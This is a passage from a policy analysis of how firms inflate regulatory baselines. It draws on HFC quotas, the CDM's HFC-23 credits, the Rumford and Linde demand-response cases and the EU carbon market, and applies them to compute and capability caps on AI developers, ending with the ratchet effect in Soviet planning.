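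Japan has also issued less than the treaty allows. METI gives Japan's limit for each year from 2019 to 2023 as 64.4 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, but the ministry gradually lowered its own ceiling on production permits and import quotas to 44.5 million in 2023. This brought companies close to the limit of 42.9 million that applied from 2024. A government can therefore issue less than a generous baseline allows, although a later government could still issue the full amount.

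### India's baseline years

India's baseline years run from 2024 to 2026, so the full three-year total cannot be known before 2027. Indian producers have had longer to prepare than Chinese producers did. By the start of 2024, they knew that China had based its quotas on past output, and during the baseline years they could see Chinese prices rising.

Their return depends on whether the Indian government follows the Chinese rule. If it does, an extra unit produced in 2026 alone will bring a firm about 5.3 units between 2028 and 2046. The treaty may also reward fast growth. Under a decision that accompanied the amendment, published by UNEP, the treaty's technical advisers are to review, four or five years before 2028, whether to let India's group delay compliance by two years if growth in the relevant industries exceeds a threshold.

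A rise in Indian output during these years would not by itself show that producers inflated it, because a growing economy needs more cooling. Output in 2027 will be a better test, because it will no longer count toward the baseline and will not yet be limited. If production falls sharply that year while sales of air conditioners stay steady, firms probably made some of the earlier gas to earn quota. If production stays high, they may have been meeting real demand, or they may be stockpiling gas before the freeze.

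### The American alternative

The United States limits HFCs under the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which Congress passed in December 2020. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) based each company's 2024 allowances on its three highest years of production or consumption between 2011 and 2019, according to the agency's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*. All of those years had ended before the Act passed, so no company could respond to it by increasing its production or consumption in them.

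Using the highest years favors firms with uneven records. An importer that brought in 40 units in each of six years and 70, 80 and 90 in the other three would average 53 over all nine years, but 80 over its best three. Alaska's halibut quotas similarly used the best five years out of seven.

This generosity does not raise the national limit. EPA's *Phase Down the Production and Consumption of Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)* gives the US consumption baseline as 302.5 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent and the target as 40% below it. A company with three unusually high years gets a larger share of that total at its competitors' expense. In China, by contrast, a producer's verified output counted toward both its own quota and the national baseline.

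To receive allowances, companies also had to have produced or imported HFCs in 2021 or 2022. This kept allowances from going to firms that had left the business, a problem newer boat owners had complained about with whiting permits. A firm winding down would have had a reason to produce or import a little in one of those years to stay eligible, but doing more would not have raised its allowance. If a company files false reports, EPA can revoke its allowances or bar it from receiving more.

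The years from 2017 to 2019 are a possible weakness. The Kigali Amendment already existed, and an American company could have expected Congress to pass a matching law, with allowances based on past use. A company that expanded in all three years might have replaced all the earlier years in its qualifying history. It would have had to guess whether Congress would act and which years EPA would choose, whereas a Chinese producer had known its baseline years since 2016 and had to guess only how the government would divide the quotas.

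## How have reported baselines been inflated in carbon and electricity markets?

Chinese refrigerant producers who wanted higher baselines had to make real gas. Companies have found baselines easier to raise in carbon crediting and in some electricity programmes, because there the baseline is an estimate of what a company would have done if nobody had paid it to change. Nobody can observe that directly. Both kinds of scheme pay for reductions in the same way:

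payment = price × (estimated level without the project − measured level)

Suppose a factory emits 100 tonnes a year and a scheme pays $10 for each tonne it cuts. If the factory cuts its emissions to 60 tonnes, it earns $400. If it convinces the scheme's administrators that it would otherwise have emitted 130 tonnes, it earns $700 for the same cut, and would earn $300 even if it cut nothing.

An inflated crediting baseline earns a company money even if the company changes nothing. A growth cap grants permission rather than payment, so an inflated baseline is worth something only to a developer that can use or sell the larger allowance.

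### The waste gas that earned more than the product

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, limited emissions from developed countries but not developing ones. Under its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of CO2-equivalent emissions it prevented. A developed country that bought the credit could emit one more tonne, so a credit for a reduction that never happened raised total emissions.

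Some of the biggest earners of carbon credits were factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant that the ozone treaties restrict. Making it also produces HFC-23 as waste. Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010) states that a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 11,700 tonnes of CO2, so destroying one tonne could earn thousands of credits. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that 19 HFC-23 projects received over 540 million credits, about a third of the CDM's total supply.

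Destroying the gas cost less than €1 per tonne of CO2-equivalent, according to Carbon Pulse, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008. Carbon Market Watch, which campaigned against the projects, calculated that plants could earn up to five times as much profit from the credits as from selling HCFC-22.

A plant that made 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year, and HFC-23 waste equal to 2% of that, would have 200 tonnes of waste to destroy. Destroying it would earn 2.34 million credits, worth €23.4 million at €10 each. The plant could earn more by making more HCFC-22, whether or not anyone needed it. It could also run the process less carefully. If that raised the waste rate from 2% to 3%, the plant would earn another €11.7 million without selling any more HCFC-22.

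The CDM's rules for these projects limited both. A plant could claim credits only for output up to its historical level, and only at a waste rate up to its historical rate. Its yearly maximum was therefore roughly

credits = past output × past waste rate × 11,700

This kept plants from expanding endlessly to earn credits, but it gave plants that would otherwise have produced less, or wasted less, a reason to go right up to the maximum. EIA (2010) described several plants whose HCFC-22 output matched the creditable amount every year, although it had been lower or more variable before crediting began. The World Bank, which had invested in HFC-23 credits, defended the rules.

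Better evidence comes from comparing the same plants with and without the chance to earn credits. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants generated significantly less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits. Schneider concluded that the main flaw in the rules was the assumption that, without credits, plants would have kept generating HFC-23 at or above their historical rate.

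Some plants may also have raised the historical level. Carbon Pulse describes a study by the research group Resources for the Future, which found that some projects had increased production in 2001–2004, the years that set the baseline. The study also found that other projects received too few credits, and that the two errors may have cancelled out. That would protect the climate under a crediting scheme, because the scheme's effect depends on the total. It would not help much under a growth cap on the largest training runs, because setting one developer's baseline too low does not lower a rival's inflated one.

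### Why the CDM's board found it hard to refuse

In 2007, the Swiss campaign group Noe21 asked for a review of the rules, according to Eco-Business' *Is the Clean Development Mechanism adding to the production of pollutants?*. Carbon Market Watch (2011) reports that the CDM's board suspended the rules in 2010, after a United Nations panel confirmed that they had major loopholes, and that the panel presented a new version in 2011.

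Schneider proposed giving plants credits for destroying waste gas only up to a strict benchmark, which would not depend on a plant's own past record. If the benchmark were one tonne of waste gas per 100 tonnes of product, a plant that produced three tonnes of gas per 100 would earn credits for only one.

Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, doubted that the board could keep to such a rule. Suppose a new plant would emit 100 units of warming gas without credits and 10 with them, while the owner's next best project would emit five. The board would prefer the other project and might announce that it will not grant the plant credits. But once the plant is running, refusing credits would add 90 units of emissions, so the board grants them. The owner expects this and builds the plant. Calel argued that the result would be the same however many times the board and plant owners repeated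 the game.

The 2010 suspension suggests that the board could refuse, at least for a time. The European Union took the simpler course of excluding HFC-23 credits from its carbon market. This reduced the reward without requiring anyone to estimate a better baseline, but it also reduced payments for destroying the gas.

A regulator running a growth cap would be in a stronger position than Calel's board. If Larkfield, the invented AI developer, doubles its November run to raise its baseline, the regulator can refuse to count the extra compute without causing further harm, because the larger model exists either way and the refusal only lowers Larkfield's later limits.

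### Russian plants after the safeguards went

Kyoto's other crediting scheme, Joint Implementation, covered projects in countries with their own emission limits, including Russia and Ukraine. The host government had to give up one emission permit for each credit, which should have made it careful about issuing them. But Russia had far more permits than it needed, so it lost little by giving some up. Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate* reports that national governments regulated 97% of the scheme's projects.

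Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, found that all the Russian plants destroying HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), another powerful greenhouse gas, increased their waste gas to unprecedented levels once producing more waste could earn more credits. In 2011, three large projects removed safeguards from their project documents, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. Crediting had begun in 2008, so the timing suggests that the safeguards had been constraining the plants.

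Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) notes that output of the main product did not rise to match at at least two of the plants. Ordinary business growth is therefore an unlikely explanation, since a plant with more customers would normally produce more of both. Kollmuss nevertheless told reporters that the researchers could not prove fraud, and Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre rejected the accusation, according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*.

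The problem went well beyond waste gases. In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) judged that about three-quarters of the scheme's credits probably did not represent additional reductions, and estimated that using them may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

### Five days at a paper mill

When electricity is scarce, a grid operator can pay large customers to use less, a practice called demand response. The operator has to estimate how much each customer would otherwise have used.

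ISO New England, which runs the grid in the north-eastern United States, started a programme of this kind in 2005. A new participant's baseline was its average hourly grid use over its first five business days. ISO New England then updated the baseline daily, except on days when it had accepted the participant's offer to cut its use. The lowest offer allowed was $50 per megawatt-hour, which was almost always below the market price, so ISO New England almost always accepted it. A participant that offered $50 every day could therefore keep its first baseline indefinitely.

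Rumford Paper Company ran a mill in Maine that needed about 95 megawatts (MW) and met most of this from its own generator. In 2007 a consultancy, Competitive Energy Services, suggested that it turn the generator down while ISO New England measured its baseline. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against the consultancy describes what followed. (FERC is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which polices US wholesale electricity markets.)

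On five business days in late July, Rumford cut its generator's output by 30 to 40 MW between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m., the hours that counted toward its baseline, and bought the missing power from the grid. Its grid use in those hours rose to between 30 and 45 MW, compared with 5 to 10 MW in the evening. Rumford then ran the generator as usual again, and ISO New England recorded this return to normal as a large reduction. The first day of these supposed reductions earned $36,193. Raising the baseline cost about $120,000, and over the next six months ISO New England paid about $3.34 million, of which Rumford received $2.84 million.

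Lincoln Paper and Tissue, another Maine mill, did the same on a smaller scale that month. It turned a generator down by 3 MW during its own five-day period, raising its daytime grid use from about 16 MW to 19 MW. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against Lincoln puts the extra cost at $10,000 and the total payments at $445,901.

### The defence, and what the companies paid

Neither Lincoln nor the consultancy disputed the main facts. They argued that no rule specified how a company with its own generator should set its baseline, or prohibited it from turning the generator down. The consultancy said nobody could define a "normal" level for a mill whose electricity purchases changed from hour to hour. Lincoln said that its generator was unreliable, and that running it already counted as demand response, so switching it off showed how much electricity the mill would have drawn without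 demand response. Both said that ISO New England had their meter data and had not objected.

FERC replied that a participant only had to run its plant as it routinely would, and that deception can be fraud even if no rule forbids the particular trick. Its best evidence was that both mills gave up their own cheaper power only during the measured hours, which made no business sense except as a way to raise the baseline. ISO New England had accurate meter readings of how much power the mills bought, but it did not know that they had turned down their generators to buy more, and checking the readings alone would not have revealed this.

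The table gives the sums in FERC's original orders and settlements. The final column draws on FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) for Rumford, *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) for Lincoln, and *All Civil Penalty Actions 2020* (2020) for the consultancy.

| Company | Received from the programme | Penalty, besides repayment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
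| Rumford | $2.84 million | $10 million | Bankrupt; settled both for $3.04 million |
| Lincoln | $379,016 | $5 million | Bankrupt; both became claims on its remaining assets |
| Competitive Energy Services | $166,841 | $7.5 million | Penalty cut to $708,159 in a 2020 settlement |

Rumford and Lincoln neither admitted nor denied fraud. The consultancy's managing member, Richard Silkman, also agreed to pay $600,000. Rumford's managers had repeatedly asked whether the plan was legitimate, and FERC records that Silkman and the consultancy assured them it was.

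The penalties looked severe but turned out much smaller, and Rumford ended up paying only $200,000 more than it had received. Including the $120,000 it spent at the start, it lost about $320,000. If nobody had noticed, it would have kept about $2.7 million. Ignoring legal costs, if Rumford had known these amounts in advance, the plan would have been worth trying unless it thought the chance of getting caught was about 90% or higher.

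ISO New England stopped the payments before the penalties were imposed. In February 2008, it tied the minimum offer to fuel prices, which raised the minimum from $50 to $121. It then accepted fewer offers, so baselines could start moving back towards actual use.

### A baseline that kept updating

Updating baselines regularly does not prevent inflation if a company can predict which days will count. One example is an Indiana plant where Linde, an industrial gas company, separates air into its component gases. The grid operator, MISO, calculated each baseline from selected days in the previous 45, normally leaving out days when it had accepted the plant's offer to cut electricity use.

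Linde worked out that seven days of heavy electricity use would set its baseline for the next 38 days. It ran the plant hard for about a week, then offered "reductions" for about six weeks while operating at a lower level it had already planned. From 2020 it also ran some equipment only to use more electricity and vented the resulting gases, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024).

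Linde agreed to repay $48.5 million and pay a $10.5 million penalty, without admitting or denying a violation. The utility that had enrolled it agreed to repay another $7.7 million. Linde's venting is the closest parallel here to a training run that a developer does only to raise its baseline. In both cases the company really uses the resource, and an accurate meter would confirm that it did.

### Poor data in the EU's first carbon market

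In the first phase of the EU's carbon market, from 2005 to 2007, governments gave power stations and factories allowances to emit CO2, mostly free and largely according to past emissions. They had little time and few records for individual sites, so they relied heavily on figures that companies supplied. A company unsure whether it had emitted 95,000 or 105,000 tonnes had a reason to report the higher figure, even if it would never have changed how it ran a plant to get more allowances.

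When verified figures arrived, they showed a surplus. Ellerman and Buchner (2008), in *Over-allocation or abatement?*, found that emissions in the first two years were about 3% below the allowances issued. It was tempting to conclude that governments had issued 3% too many. But companies also had to pay a significant price for CO2 in those years, so some of the surplus may have come from real cuts:

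surplus = (allowances − emissions without the scheme) + (emissions without the scheme − actual emissions)

Suppose governments issue 103 allowances and companies emit 100 tonnes, leaving a surplus of three allowances. The companies might have emitted 101 tonnes without the scheme, in which case governments issued two allowances too many and companies cut one tonne. The same surplus could also arise if they would have emitted 105 tonnes, in which case governments issued two allowances too few and companies cut five tonnes.

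Ellerman and Buchner used data on individual sites to propose a measure of over-allocation that does not treat every spare allowance as a mistake. Real cuts are cheaper at some sites than at others, so if almost every site in an industry has allowances to spare, a generous allocation is a likely explanation.

In *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009) used earlier industrial emissions to estimate what each country would have emitted without the scheme, then compared this estimate with the country's allowances and verified emissions. They found over-allocation and real cuts, but also countries with too few allowances and countries that emitted more than expected. These findings depend on the same kind of unobservable baseline that causes trouble in crediting, although here it was estimated by independent researchers with no allowances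 to gain.

The surplus was small compared with the growth a cap might permit. If every developer's baseline were 3% too high under a cap of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the error would equal about three weeks of permitted growth. Rumford, by contrast, inflated its daytime grid use roughly fivefold, and a fivefold error in a compute baseline would equal three and a half years of permitted growth.

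### When inflation stops paying

Rumford's plan was cheap because the measuring period was short. Buying extra power cost Rumford about $24,000 a day. If ISO New England had averaged a full year of about 250 business days, the same increase would have cost $6 million, more than twice what Rumford earned over roughly six months of payments. Rumford would have broken even with a measuring period of about 118 business days.

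A long measuring period offers less protection under a growth cap, because a higher baseline benefits the developer for many years, and it offers none if only the developer's largest training run counts. Records from before the scheme can serve the same purpose as a control date. If ISO New England had compared each mill's grid use over the five days with its use in the previous months, it would have noticed both increases, although it would still have needed generator records to explain them.

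Outside benchmarks are better at preventing inflation, because a company cannot raise them by changing its own behaviour. Engineers could judge how little waste HFC-23 a well-run plant produces. It is harder to say how much compute a well-run AI developer ought to use, so a regulator would probably need some record of how much each developer or the industry had used.

The EU's carbon market began with poor records but required verified reports every year from then on, which gave officials better figures for later phases. For AI, a legislature could require audited compute reports before it decides whether to impose a growth cap.

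To penalize false baselines, FERC had to collect money from two bankrupt mills, whereas a regulator that discovered a false compute baseline could recalculate it and cut the developer's next allowance. The regulator could not, however, undo training already done under the false baseline.

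## How could an AI developer inflate its reported starting point, and how would it show?

An AI developer could inflate its compute baseline by running chips on useless work, by choosing what to count, or by reporting operations that never took place. An auditor would need different evidence to detect each method. Power readings can expose an invented training run but not a pointless one, because the pointless run does use the power. Similarly, when Rumford bought electricity to raise its baseline, the meters recorded that electricity accurately.

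### Runs of little use

A developer could pad its baseline fairly cheaply by training a model for far longer than is useful. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. An extra 10^26 FLOP would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, which a leading developer could afford. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) cites a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026 from the company's share filing. The padding would equal about 1.6% of that bill.

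Chip purchases, power use and cloud bills would show that the run took place. To show that it had no purpose beyond raising the baseline, an auditor would need the developer's plans and budgets from before the cap was likely, and evidence of whether anyone tested or used the resulting model. The engineers who scheduled the run would probably know why.

Long training is weak evidence of inflation by itself. Companies often train a small model past the point where a larger one would have given better results for the same compute, because the small model is cheaper to run for customers. The auditor could look at the model's loss during the run, but a developer could reasonably say that it had hoped for more improvement.

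### One developer, two totals

Accounting choices can move a baseline much further than most padding does, and at no cost. The table shows the compute that Larkfield, the fictional developer, used in its baseline year.

| Activity | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same model | 0.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Failed and abandoned runs | 0.3 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
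| Small experiments | 0.9 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| Generating synthetic training data | 0.5 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| Runs by an affiliated company | 0.8 × 10^26 | 4.0 × 10^26 |

All of this computing took place, and there is a case for counting each item. Failed runs and experiments teach researchers how to build the final model. Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, passes on some of the first model's ability. But counting everything makes the total four times as large as the narrow count.

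Suppose Larkfield reports the broad total, 4 × 10^26 FLOP, under a growth cap of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. It may use 6.3 × 10^26 the next year. If the regulator then agrees to count only final pretraining runs, Larkfield can put the whole allowance into one run, more than six times the size of its last one. The regulator's records will show growth of 58%, and every number Larkfield reported will be accurate. With the same definition and the same mix of work in both years, the final run could have grown only to 1.58 × 10^26. The switch therefore allows a final run four times as large, a difference equal to three years of permitted growth.

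Smaller changes would attract less notice. If Larkfield persuaded the regulator to stop counting experiments, and nothing else changed, it would gain more than six months.

When a company changes an accounting method, it normally restates the previous year's figures under the new one. A growth cap could require the same. Larkfield's baseline would then fall to 10^26 FLOP when the narrow definition took effect, and the extra growth allowed by the change would disappear. This works only if the developer has kept records detailed enough to recount the previous year's compute.

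Two companies may also claim the same run when one rents compute from the other or is affiliated with it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the computing power that each leading developer uses rather than owns, since some of them rent most of theirs. A regulator would need one rule, applied to everyone, for which company counts the compute. If a cluster's owner and its tenant both include its output in their baselines, the cap will permit growth from twice the real starting point.

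A developer could also exploit the definition of an operation. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or, faster, with less precise 8-bit ones, and a plain FLOP count treats both the same. Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), says 8-bit operations run about 2 times as fast on Nvidia's older chips and 4.4 times as fast on its Rubin chips. A developer could therefore fill its baseline year with 8-bit operations, then ask the regulator to convert later work into 16-bit equivalents, which would shrink the later total it reports.

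### What outsiders can estimate

Outside researchers could not easily tell which of Larkfield's totals was true. In December 2026, Kaplan said that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Outsiders had long assumed that Anthropic used much more compute (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026).

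Nesov's estimate shows how such errors arise. Nesov had guessed, partly from what the models probably cost to run, that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. After Kaplan's statement, Nesov considered what would follow if the true figure were a quarter of that. Perhaps Anthropic had used the equivalent of 25,000 chips instead of 50,000, and had trained with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. Each change halves the number of operations, so an outsider who knew the exact number of chips could still have been wrong by a factor of two by assuming the wrong number format.

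A developer could overstate its starting point more safely if outside estimates were already too high. If it had used 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 3 × 10^26, anyone who had estimated 3 × 10^26 would think the report was accurate. The developer would have gained three years of permitted growth.

Kaplan's statement is useful evidence because it predates any growth cap, so Anthropic had no allowance to gain from a higher figure. If the company later reported 3 × 10^26 FLOP for one of those models, a regulator could cite the statement to challenge that figure. backslashN relays a clarification that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic could not easily attribute the difference to reinforcement learning. But the statement covers only "most" models, and Nesov thinks the strongest ones used more. If a cap counts only the largest run, the statement does not rule out a higher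 figure for that run.

Estimates of companies' total compute are also rough. An Epoch AI researcher admits to not having a great estimate of how much each of the five best-resourced frontier developers uses.

### Chips, power and bills

Inside records can do better. Larkfield's chips can perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second in training, so in a year they can do at most

2 × 10^19 × 3.15 × 10^7 = 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP

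If a regulator knew from delivery records how many chips Larkfield had, it could reject a claim of 10^27 at once. But a claim of 5 × 10^26 would be possible with that many chips, even if the true total was 4 × 10^26.

Power readings narrow the range further. Suppose the chips and their cooling draw 70 megawatts at full load. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 58 days and uses about 97,000 megawatt-hours. If Larkfield claims a second run of that size in November and December, but the electricity company's hourly readings show the site was mostly idle, the claim is false. If the site was busy, Larkfield may have been training a model or serving customers.

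| Record | What it could disprove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip deliveries | A total larger than the chips could perform | Whether the chips were in use |
| Hourly power readings | A run while the chips were idle | What busy chips were doing |
| Cloud bills | Rented chip-hours that nobody supplied, or that two companies both claim | Number precision and purpose |
| Job logs | A wrong size, date or precision for a run | Whether someone altered the logs |
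| Staff testimony | A false explanation for a run | The exact number of operations |

The power and cloud records are valuable because another company holds a copy. Purchase contracts are less valuable. Downing reports that Anthropic's filing details $800 billion in chip contracts, but an order for future hardware doesn't show what hardware was running in the baseline year.

### How accurate would an audit be?

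In September, Anthropic took a first step towards regular reporting by disclosing estimates for 13–20 July. Safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute and AI-driven research took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The two categories may overlap, since AI can do safety research. Both figures are shares, so they would not give a regulator a total from which to set a baseline. A developer that knew which week would count could also change its behaviour for that week, as Rumford did.

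Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The verified disclosures that Larsen and Dean proposed in November would go further. The job log would record each research job's owner, chip type, running time, code and data. It would divide all the company's compute among serving customers, safeguards against misuse, capabilities research, other research and idle chips. The public report would include an error estimate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities.

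Larsen and Dean do not think this basic method would work against a company determined to cheat, but they estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even then. If a cap used total compute as the baseline, a 6% error would be worth about six weeks of permitted growth, which is tolerable.

The inflation could be much greater under a cap based on the largest run. For a company with Anthropic's half-year compute bill, an error of 6% of total compute would be about $530 million, enough to buy 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP at the prices assumed above. By relabelling that much other work as part of its largest run, the company could make a run of 10^26 FLOP look almost five times as large. The auditor would have to check that run separately, against the run's logs and the finished model.

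*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that auditors must check both that the compute they can see is used as claimed and that the company has no hidden compute elsewhere. In a baseline year, a developer that wants a larger allowance has no reason to hide compute, so the auditor should look harder for invented or pointless work. Hidden compute becomes the greater danger once the cap begins.

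Publishing the evidence may be harder than collecting it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that it had relied on redacted material. A baseline auditor could show such evidence to the regulator in confidence, but rivals would then have to trust the regulator's figure.

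### Would other rules keep figures low?

Some laws impose duties on developers whose models exceed a training-compute threshold, which may reduce the temptation to overstate compute. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk.

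These laws do discourage a developer just below a threshold from exaggerating. If a company used 8 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 1.2 × 10^26, it would come under SB 53. But under a cap of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the higher figure would also give it more than ten months' worth of extra growth. The company would have to weigh that growth against SB 53's duties.

AI developers' legal duties are fairly light at present. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's law, SB 53, did not cover a hack involving OpenAI's AI.

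Developers well above the thresholds have even less to lose by inflating their figures. Larkfield's model already counts as 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP under California's definition, and reporting 3 × 10^26 would bring it no new duties under SB 53. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associated leading models with roughly 10^27 FLOP while arguing that a proposed cutoff at 10^25 would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A developer at 10^27 would already be a hundred times above that cutoff, so doubling its reported figure would not change whether the cutoff applied.

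The reply therefore works best for small developers, whose baselines matter least to the frontier. It also applies only to the baseline year. After that, reporting a low figure helps a developer stay within its allowance and avoid other duties, so both sets of rules would encourage underreporting.

Regulators could make better use of the opposing incentives by working from the same records. If Larkfield reported 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to California and 4 × 10^26 to the authority running the cap, it would have to show that differences in definitions explained the whole gap. Larsen and Dean propose putting compute disclosures first in the safety frameworks SB 53 requires and later in financial reports, where false statements carry more serious liability. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the numbers more carefully themselves.

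### A high first score and low later ones

A developer facing a cap on capability growth, like one facing a loss limit, would want its first model to look strong and its later ones weak. It can influence the scores without changing the models, because results depend on the test settings. A model usually does better with more time, more attempts and tools such as a search engine. Radar Digital notes that the scores Kaplan compared came from different test settings.

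Suppose a cap allows a gain of 7 points a year on a capability index. Larkfield's model scores 150 with one attempt at each question and 155 with ten. The company records 155 as its baseline, so its next model may score up to 162. It then tests that model with one attempt at each question. If the new model scores 162, it is 12 points better than the old one under the same conditions, but the recorded gain is only 7. The extra 5 points equal more than eight months of permitted growth.

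A developer could also use measurement error to argue for a higher baseline. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes about half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few long tasks, the human completion times for those were often guesses, and the model could already do most of the tasks. If a cap allowed one doubling a year, a developer that got 66 hours accepted as its baseline instead of 12 would gain about two and a half years of allowed growth.

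The range gets even wider as models approach the limit of what a test can measure. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could then measure, according to a report by Anthropic. A developer could propose almost any higher number as its baseline, and nobody could use the test to disprove it.

A test also stops measuring growth once models score near its maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. If a cap allowed scores to rise three points a year from a baseline of 90.2%, a developer could hardly break it, however capable its models became.

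METR responded to this problem in November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were still worse at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

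Harder tasks make it possible to tell strong models apart again. But a regulator that compares a baseline from the old tasks with a later score from the new ones repeats the mistake of changing definitions. A developer would prefer a baseline measured on coding, where its model does well, and later tests of judgement, where progress may look slower.

Equal steps on a scale may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's measure using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed this range some time ago, but a smaller developer whose models are still within it could multiply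 its baseline with little real improvement.

A regulator could avoid several of these problems by requiring each developer to keep its baseline model. Whenever the developer had a new model to test, an independent evaluator would run both models on the same tasks with the same settings. If the tests changed, the evaluator would retest the baseline model on the new ones. The tasks would need to stay secret, because a developer could train its baseline model on known questions to raise the score. The evaluator would also have to look for abilities that a developer had trained a later model not to show.

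## What is the ratchet effect, and which way does it push under a cap?

Once a regulator has set an accurate baseline, it still has to decide whether each year's results should change later limits. Soviet planners faced the same decision about factory targets, and they usually adjusted later targets based on results. Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) described managers who held output down because this year's result became next year's target.

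The bonus system gave managers little reason to take that risk. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models the older Soviet scheme as a payment for meeting the target, with a small addition for each unit above the target and a larger deduction for each unit below. Suppose a factory has a target of 1,000 tractors and could make 1,100. Making all 1,100 brings a modest extra bonus this year. But if the planners then raise the target to 1,100, one late delivery of steel could cut next year's bonus. A manager who makes 1,010 meets the target and keeps some capacity in reserve.

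In *The Ratchet*, Keren, Miller and Thornton calculated the output that would earn a manager the most in bonuses over time. It was usually, but not always, below the factory's capacity.

The same thing happened in American factories. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) quotes a worker at a large tyre plant from a book published in 1931. When people in one department raised their piece-rate earnings to $12 a day, the company cut the rate. After that, the workers took care not to earn more than $7, although they could have made far more tyres.

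### How much of a bonus the ratchet takes away

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, treated the manager's choice as a multi-year problem in which better results bring a reward now and more ambitious targets later. A simple version of this problem shows how much of the reward is left after accounting for the later targets.

Let b be the bonus for each unit of output above the target. Let λ (lambda) be the fraction of each surprise that planners build into the next target, where a surprise is the gap between output and target:

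next target = this target + λ × (output − this target)

Let r be the manager's yearly discount rate, so that the manager values a payment of 1 + r next year as much as a payment of 1 today.

Now suppose the manager makes one extra unit this year and returns to the old output afterwards. The extra unit earns b. Next year's target is higher by λ, which costs the manager λb. Because output is back to normal, planners then lower the target again by a fraction λ of that increase, so λ(1 − λ) of it is left in the following year, and so on. Discounted to today, the losses add up to

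b × [λ/(1 + r) + λ(1 − λ)/(1 + r)² + λ(1 − λ)²/(1 + r)³ + …] = b × λ/(r + λ)

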